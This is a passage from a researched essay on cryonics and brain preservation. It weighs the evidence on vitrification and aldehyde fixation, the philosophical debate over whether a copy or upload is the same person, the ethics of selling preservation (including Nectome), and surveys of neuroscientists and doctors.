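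A more important limit for memory is that the team did not strengthen particular synapses before cooling and check whether they were still strong after rewarming. They strengthened synapses only after rewarming, which shows that the tissue could still store something new. They also found that the overall balance between excitatory and inhibitory signals was unchanged, and took this as a sign that vitrification had not distorted synapse strengths. That is reassuring, but the overall balance can stay the same while individual synapses change.

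German and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that brain function arises from brain structure. The results refute the view that a brain needs uninterrupted activity to work, but they cannot show that the wiring alone is enough for it to work, because vitrification also holds the molecules in place, including those that Hendricks thinks store memories.

### Fixing the brain before cooling it

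McIntyre and Fahy avoided the conflict between shrinkage and toxicity by giving up on keeping the tissue alive. In their method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, they pump glutaraldehyde, a chemical fixative, through the blood vessels of an anaesthetised animal. It links proteins together and anchors them to the cell's internal skeleton, which stops enzymes from working. Almost all decay ends within minutes, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's account in *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, and after an hour of perfusion the brain can sit at room temperature for days without much change.

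The cells are already dead by then, so the toxicity of the cryoprotectant hardly matters and the team can take its time. They add a detergent-like chemical that opens the blood-brain barrier, raise the concentration of cryoprotectant gradually so that the brain does not shrink, and then cool the brain until it vitrifies. The journal *Cryobiology* accepted their paper in September 2015.

To win a Brain Preservation Foundation prize, a team had to satisfy independent judges who examined the brain with an electron microscope. McIntyre and Fahy's rabbit brain won the small mammal prize in 2016. "Every neuron and synapse looks beautifully preserved across the entire brain," Hayworth said in the foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize*. McIntyre and Fahy won again in 2018 with a pig brain, according to *CRYONICS 1st Quarter 2019*.

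The prize-winning work showed that a whole mammal brain can keep its wiring in cold storage, but Hayworth said in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics* that it did not vindicate the methods cryonics companies were using. No cryonics company had entered. When researchers tested a supposedly similar method on an animal, without fixation, it fell short of even his minimal expectations under ideal laboratory conditions, and he gave up his membership of a cryonics organisation. He conceded that the resulting shrinkage might have damaged the circuits, or might only have squashed them too badly to be read with existing microscopes.

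Unlike Suozzi, the winning animals were healthy, and the fixative reached their brains while their hearts were still beating. Hayworth wanted other laboratories to repeat the result and then test the method on animals in a condition like that of dying patients or people who had just died. In human trials, he wanted doctors to measure how much of each brain the chemicals had reached and to examine small samples under an electron microscope.

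### Alcor's choice of viable tissue

Fixation suits someone who hopes for uploading, since a scan only needs the brain to be readable. It is a poor choice for someone who hopes to wake up in the same brain, because a future repairer would have to undo the chemical links throughout the tissue. Alcor based its answer to Hendricks on this second hope. It said it tries to preserve all the fine details of the brain and keep the tissue viable, but that preservation does not have to be perfect, because cryonics could work as long as someone could infer the brain's original state from its damaged state.

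Merkle described the choice between the two methods as one between "better pictures" and "better biological viability". He wrote that neuroscientists wanted the pictures, while Alcor had traditionally preferred viability. He acknowledged that shrinkage makes fine nerve fibres hard to trace with existing technology, but predicted that future molecular machines would trace them without difficulty.

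This defence has two weaknesses. De Wolf's estimate implies that Alcor's patients lose viability during the perfusion. If so, Alcor gave up the clear pictures without keeping the tissue alive. Merkle's machines also do not exist, so no one can check whether a shrunken brain holds enough information for them to work with. Alcor replied that no rigorous study had shown that its procedures destroy what makes up a person's identity. That was a fair objection to Hendricks' certainty, but no rigorous study had shown that the procedures preserve identity either.

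### A human brain after a decade in storage

Fahy has since examined the brain of an Alcor patient, L. Stephen Coles, who studied people who live past 110. Coles arranged for researchers to study his preserved brain before he died in 2014. According to Developments Today's *An Unusual Scientific Collaboration*, Alcor's facility in Scottsdale has kept it at about −146 °C ever since. Fahy and his colleagues reported on it in 2026, alongside work on animal brains, in "Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification".

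The blog review *Honey, I shrunk the brain* explains that viewers could make out synapses in earlier images of vitrified brains, but the tissue had shrunk too much for them to follow the branches of individual neurons. Fahy's team restored water to samples to reverse the shrinkage. However, they examined the rehydrated human tissue only with a light microscope, which cannot resolve the finest branches and synapses. The reviewer therefore called the team's paper an important advance but concluded that no one can yet tell whether the connections in Coles' tissue are traceable.

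Other research suggests that death does not immediately erase the brain's structure. Garrood, Thorn and colleagues (2025), in *Preservation of cellular structure via immersion fixation in brain banking*, studied donated human brains that had been soaked in fixative after death. Under an electron microscope, they could see synapses and follow them from one thin section to the next. They could also trace nerve fibres coated in myelin, a fatty layer. But the tissue had small holes, and in places the layers of myelin had separated. The thin, uncoated branches that make up much of the brain's wiring are harder to follow. The brains had not been vitrified, so the study is evidence about the effects of a delay like Suozzi's, but not about the effects of what Alcor did next.

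### The molecules that Hendricks named

None of these researchers measured the protein modifications, gene activity or placement of molecules that Hendricks considered essential. German and colleagues did find indirect evidence about a few molecules. The synapses they tested could still transmit signals and strengthen, which requires particular receptors, so enough of those receptors must have survived in working order. German and colleagues left the effects of vitrification on gene activity and protein production to later research.

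*Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports measurements of gene activity in a simpler kind of tissue, organoids, which are small clumps of human brain cells grown in a laboratory. After rewarming, the organoids had normal electrical activity and about the same levels of the molecular markers that distinguish cell types. These markers show that a neuron is still the same kind of neuron, but not whether each synapse has kept its mixture of proteins, which is where Hendricks thinks a memory might lie.

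Glutaraldehyde may hold proteins in position better than plain vitrification does, because it cross-links them. But the prize judges examined the brains' structure, and some neuroscientists told Harmon that fixatives erase information an accurate simulation would need.

A direct test is possible in *C. elegans*. Researchers could repeat the salt training that Ohno and colleagues used, vitrify the worms, and check after rewarming whether the insulin receptor was still at the synapses and whether the worms still avoided the salt.

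## Copying a mind, selling cryonics, and what neuroscientists think

Even if a brain survived storage intact and someone built a perfect simulation of it, Hendricks would deny that the dead person had come back.

### Whether a copy is the same person

Hayworth replied that nobody who moves their files and programs to a new laptop asks whether some essence stayed behind in the old one. He thinks the same reasoning applies to humans, because he regards them as biological robots and consciousness as a kind of computation.

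To show this, Hayworth asked Hendricks to imagine that he and an exact copy of himself wake up in separate, identical rooms, and that someone blows up one of the rooms at random. Both men have the same memories and character, and nothing in either room shows which of them is the original. Hayworth concluded that it makes no fundamental difference which one dies. He argued that anyone who disagrees must think the original has some ingredient that physics leaves out, a belief he called "vitalism".

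Hendricks accepted that even if a replica matched him atom for atom, neither of them would be more real or more conscious than the other. But each would rather not be the one who is blown up, he wrote, and an evolved instinct for self-preservation explains that without any vitalism. He added that such thought experiments are a poor guide to what future technology will do. That is true, but Hayworth was asking whether a successful upload would count as survival, not whether anyone will achieve one.

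The symmetry shows that neither man has a better claim to be the person who existed before the copying, but the man in the doomed room may still lose something. As one commenter told Hayworth, "If my room blows up, I'm still quite dead."

Hayworth had anticipated this reaction in *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), in which a researcher tells a man named John that he will copy him and then jab one of the two Johns with a pin. John says beforehand that it does not matter which one, but once he has been copied, John A dreads the pin and John B is relieved that it is not for him. Hayworth took this as proof that people are illogical about the self, since the two Johns are still almost identical.

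But John may be consistent. Before the copying, he has an equal stake in both later Johns because both will develop out of him. Afterwards, only one of them will carry on from what John A is thinking and feeling. In the comments on Fight Aging!, Mike Perry wrote that doubles who argue over which of them should die have already begun to live separate lives, so by then they are two people. He still believed that a person could survive in a duplicate.

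The dispute therefore depends on what makes someone the same person over time. An accurate simulation of a dead person is that person if memories and character are enough, but somebody else if survival requires the same brain. A third view is that survival requires an unbroken stream of experience, but this implies that when surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, the patient dies and a different person wakes up. No experiment can decide between these views, because the simulation would remember the person's life and claim to be that person whichever view is right.

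*In Defense of Cryonics* took the first view, arguing that whoever wakes up tomorrow is also only a near-identical twin of today's self, connected to it by memory. Hayworth prefers this view too, but conceded in 2010 that "Science gives us only facts not value judgments" and that people must decide for themselves what to regard as their true self. That concession undermines his charge of vitalism, because Hendricks can accept every physical fact about the two rooms and still care about something other than his memories.

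Supporters of cryonics disagree about uploading. Fight Aging! called Hendricks' case against cryonics incoherent but shared his opinion of uploading, because "a copy of you is not you". In *Why I'm not trying to freeze and revive a mouse*, Andrew McKenzie of the provider Sparks Brain Preservation describes a poll of 22 people in the field. Most thought that a simulation of a whole brain, called an emulation, could continue a person's experience, but a significant minority did not.

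Hendricks' objection does not apply to repair because, as Alcor pointed out, mending the same brain that went into storage does not create a copy. Conventional cell repair most clearly avoids the objection, but the people in McKenzie's poll thought it was the least likely method to work. They put the chance that it could ever revive anyone already preserved at about 25%, compared with 50% to 60% for emulation and for reconstruction with molecular nanotechnology. Reconstruction could count as repair or as copying, depending on how much of the original brain ends up in the result.

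### Selling a service before it works

Hendricks thought that cryonics companies exploit vulnerable people when they treat what is conceivable as practical. He told Hayworth in a comment that Suozzi had not struck him as especially credulous or ill-informed, but he worried that anyone making decisions at the end of life is easy to exploit.

Another commenter, JadedRationalist, found a flaw in his comparison with selling tickets to Mars. Someone who wants to visit Mars can wait until the rockets work, but a dying person cannot. By the time doctors can revive the dead, they may also be able to cure whatever killed them, so nobody would need preserving. Banning the sale of cryonics until revival works would in effect ban it permanently.

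Hayworth's rule avoids this problem because it requires evidence of preservation, not revival. He wrote that nobody should pay $80,000 without rigorous evidence that the method preserves at least the connectome, and that only regulated doctors should carry it out. Researchers can already check preservation in animals, as the prize judges did. Hayworth also complained that selling unproven methods makes it impossible for mainstream scientists to discuss the subject civilly.

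Alcor replied that it is a charitable non-profit and does not profit from placing patients in storage. This answers Hendricks' remark about "those who profit", but a non-profit can also mislead its customers. Alcor's better argument was that choosing cryonics can be rational without proof of revival, as long as there are good reasons to think enough information survives.

*In Defense of Cryonics* added that customers know the odds. Its author, who had no plans to sign up, reported that Alcor put the chance of reviving a customer between 0.023% and 15%. An organisation that publishes such figures is hardly promising resurrection, and to that extent Hendricks' contempt seems misplaced. But the higher figure is about 650 times the lower one, which leaves buyers with little idea how poor the odds are. With a fee of $80,000, the price per expected revival is about $530,000 at the higher chance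 and $350 million at the lower.

### How readers responded

Business Insider India asked Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, another large American provider, for a response, and printed Alcor's statement. The article's summary overstated Hendricks' claim by saying that consciousness is dynamic and cannot be frozen in time. Hendricks had allowed that preserving the relevant molecular features might be possible in theory. BioEdge weakened his case by mistakenly reporting that nobody could map the worm's nervous system, because a missing map would only show that the work was unfinished.

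The journalist Corey Pein was much harsher than Hendricks and mainly targeted the Times. In *Everybody Freeze!* (The Baffler, 2016), he called Harmon's feature "gullible", accused the paper of shaping the story by leaving out facts, and described the people who preserved Suozzi as "creepy scam artists". The charge of omission is unfair to Harmon, who reported the discouraging scan of Suozzi's brain and quoted scientists who doubted that uploading was near.

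In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *MIT Technology Review - Michael Hendricks opinion on Cryonics* (Ruzeil, 2015), the users AndreInfante and V_V argued over who had the burden of proof. AndreInfante cited Alcor's studies of dog brains and said that Hendricks could do the experiment himself if he doubted them. V_V replied that a dog's brain is easier to vitrify because it weighs about 70 grams, compared with 1,300 to 1,400 for a human brain, and that no independent team had repeated the work. V_V was right that anyone who offers a service should supply the evidence for it, but Hendricks' claim that revival is "certainly impossible" needs evidence too.

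Fight Aging! made this criticism most clearly, complaining that Hendricks had gone from "this is hard" to "it can't be done" without even outlining what preservation destroys. The last part is not quite fair, because Hendricks did name the molecular features he had in mind, but he gave no evidence for his claims about them.

When Merkle asked Hendricks for references, Hendricks first sent a critical comment from someone he did not name, then a long and friendly email, and then the link to the Brain Preservation Foundation. Merkle nevertheless called him "one of the more honest and scientifically educated critics". The email raised a different kind of objection, that people do future generations a favour by "getting out of the way", which is a reason to oppose cryonics even if it works.

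Kenneth Miller's opinion piece in the Times made a similar scientific argument. The Brain Preservation Foundation quotes him as writing that a connectome might give the average strength of each connection, while the actual strength varies over time. He also thought an accurate simulation might require the molecular state of every synapse. But he saw no reason in principle why uploading could not happen "in the very far future", even if it took "thousands or even millions of years". His view is close to Hendricks' comment to Hayworth, and milder than the end of Hendricks' article.

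The foundation answered Miller with an argument that also applies to Hendricks. It said the brain is a noisy system and so is unlikely to rely on details at the scale of single molecules. It also asked how much a person would need to keep. Someone might accept a generic replacement for the features that govern how quickly they learn if their own memories survived.

### Hendricks on Nectome

In 2018 McIntyre's startup, Nectome, was trying to turn aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation into a business. It planned to connect terminally ill patients to a heart-lung machine under general anaesthesia and pump in the fixative while they were still alive. MIT Technology Review asked Hendricks about it for *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* (2018), and he said that "burdening future generations with our brain banks is just comically arrogant". He hoped people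 in the future would be appalled that the richest people in history had tried to live forever at their descendants' expense, and called those behind such schemes "cartoon bad guys".

These remarks, like the email to Merkle, are about fairness to future people. They don't address whether memories survive or retract any of Hendricks' 2015 article. For a scientific objection, Fortune (2018) reprinted his old line about "abjectly false hope". But the strongest part of that sentence was about the frozen tissue in cryonics companies' tanks, and Nectome used a fixative to preserve the brain better. His doubt about reading a memory from a preserved brain does apply to Nectome, and MIT Technology Review noted that there was still no evidence that memories can be found in dead tissue.

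Readers of Fight Aging!'s *Nectome Seeks to Commercialize Aldehyde Stabilized Brain Cryopreservation* argued about the burden on future generations. One asked whether people who go to hospital with a heart attack are arrogant too. Another pointed out that people in storage have already paid for it. A third asked who would pay for the infrastructure to run the simulated minds. Hendricks' objection is stronger against simulation than against storage, since a fund can cover liquid nitrogen, but nobody can yet estimate what it costs to run a mind.

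Nectome also shows how hard it is to separate the conceivable from the practical, as Hendricks does. The company was not yet selling preservation, but 25 people, including the investor Sam Altman, had each paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join its waiting list. Nectome had also changed its slogan from "We archive your mind" to "Committed to the goal of archiving your mind".

Hayworth told MIT Technology Review that McIntyre was walking "a very fine line" and might already have crossed it, because the company could seem to be enticing people to commit suicide. He later told Gizmodo that Nectome appeared to be "playing by the rules", since it had not promised services to anyone. The MIT Media Lab ended its subcontract with the company within weeks, as Korosec (2018) reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*.

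### What neuroscientists and doctors believe

Hendricks wrote as though neuroscience had settled what memories are made of. In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie used a survey to test whether neuroscientists agree on this. Between August and October 2024, they invited 305 researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and 4,125 people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. They offered the memory specialists $75 and the others $20. Of the 312 people who responded, 33 were memory specialists, and 230 finished the survey.

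Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". Hendricks had claimed the opposite. But a majority also thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. The two answers are compatible, because the strength of a synapse depends on its molecules. Most respondents would probably reject Hendricks' account of memory but agree with him that a wiring diagram alone is not enough.

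Respondents were more divided on whether anyone could ever read a memory from a static brain. 45.6% agreed that someone could in theory read at least one specific memory, such as a password, from a complete snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. The researchers then asked respondents to estimate probabilities, assuming that aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation had worked perfectly on a laboratory animal.

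| What the preserved brain would allow in theory | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| An emulation with the animal's long-term memories, using recordings from other members of its species | 40% |
| The same emulation, using recordings from that animal's own brain cells | 62% |

The median was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few people gave estimates near the median. The first two estimates are also suspiciously close, since an emulation needs far more information than decoding a few memories and so ought to be less likely. This suggests that many people gave rough guesses. Some said so in their comments, and one called the answer "wild speculation".

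The median respondent expected an emulation of *C. elegans* by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Only 10.3% put the chance of ever emulating a human below 10%. Few of these neuroscientists would therefore call simulation "beyond the promise of technology", although most thought it would come too late for anyone alive today.

Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the others responded to the survey. The specialists' median estimate for decoding memories was 30%, compared with 50% for the others, but too few specialists responded to show whether they really are more sceptical. The researchers also have a stake in the subject. McKenzie works for a preservation provider, Kendziorra is at the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book on why people should abolish death. These interests don't make the answers wrong, but they are a reason for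 other researchers to repeat the survey.

A forum post, *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*, treated the results as a strong reason to reconsider signing up. But the estimates are for ideal preservation, which Suozzi did not receive. If a real patient had a one in four chance of preservation that good, an estimate of 40% would fall to 10%, before allowing for the chance that storage fails or nobody ever builds the emulation. The survey is good evidence that neuroscientists have not settled the question, which counts against Hendricks' certainty. It is much weaker evidence about the brain itself, because no one has yet read a memory from a preserved brain.

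The same team put similar questions to 334 American doctors in October 2025. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) describes a patient whose brain is preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with its synapses and the distribution of its key molecules intact. The doctors gave a median probability of 25.5% that the brain would keep enough of the patient's memory and personality for revival to be possible some day. When asked more generally whether preservation could allow revival, 27.9% found it plausible and 47% implausible.

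The doctors were less hostile to the practice than Hendricks. 58.1% thought that discussing preservation with a dying patient and helping the patient to get it could be compassionate care if the idea eased the patient's distress, while 20.1% disagreed. Some raised his other objections in their comments, asking whether preservation offers false hope and whether a revived patient would be the same person.

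The researchers compared the 25.5% with success rates for accepted emergency treatments. For example, 22% of patients given resuscitation after a cardiac arrest outside hospital survive long enough to be admitted. The researchers acknowledged that the two kinds of uncertainty differ, but the difference is large enough to make the comparison misleading, because the resuscitation figure comes from counting patients who lived and nobody has ever revived a preserved person.
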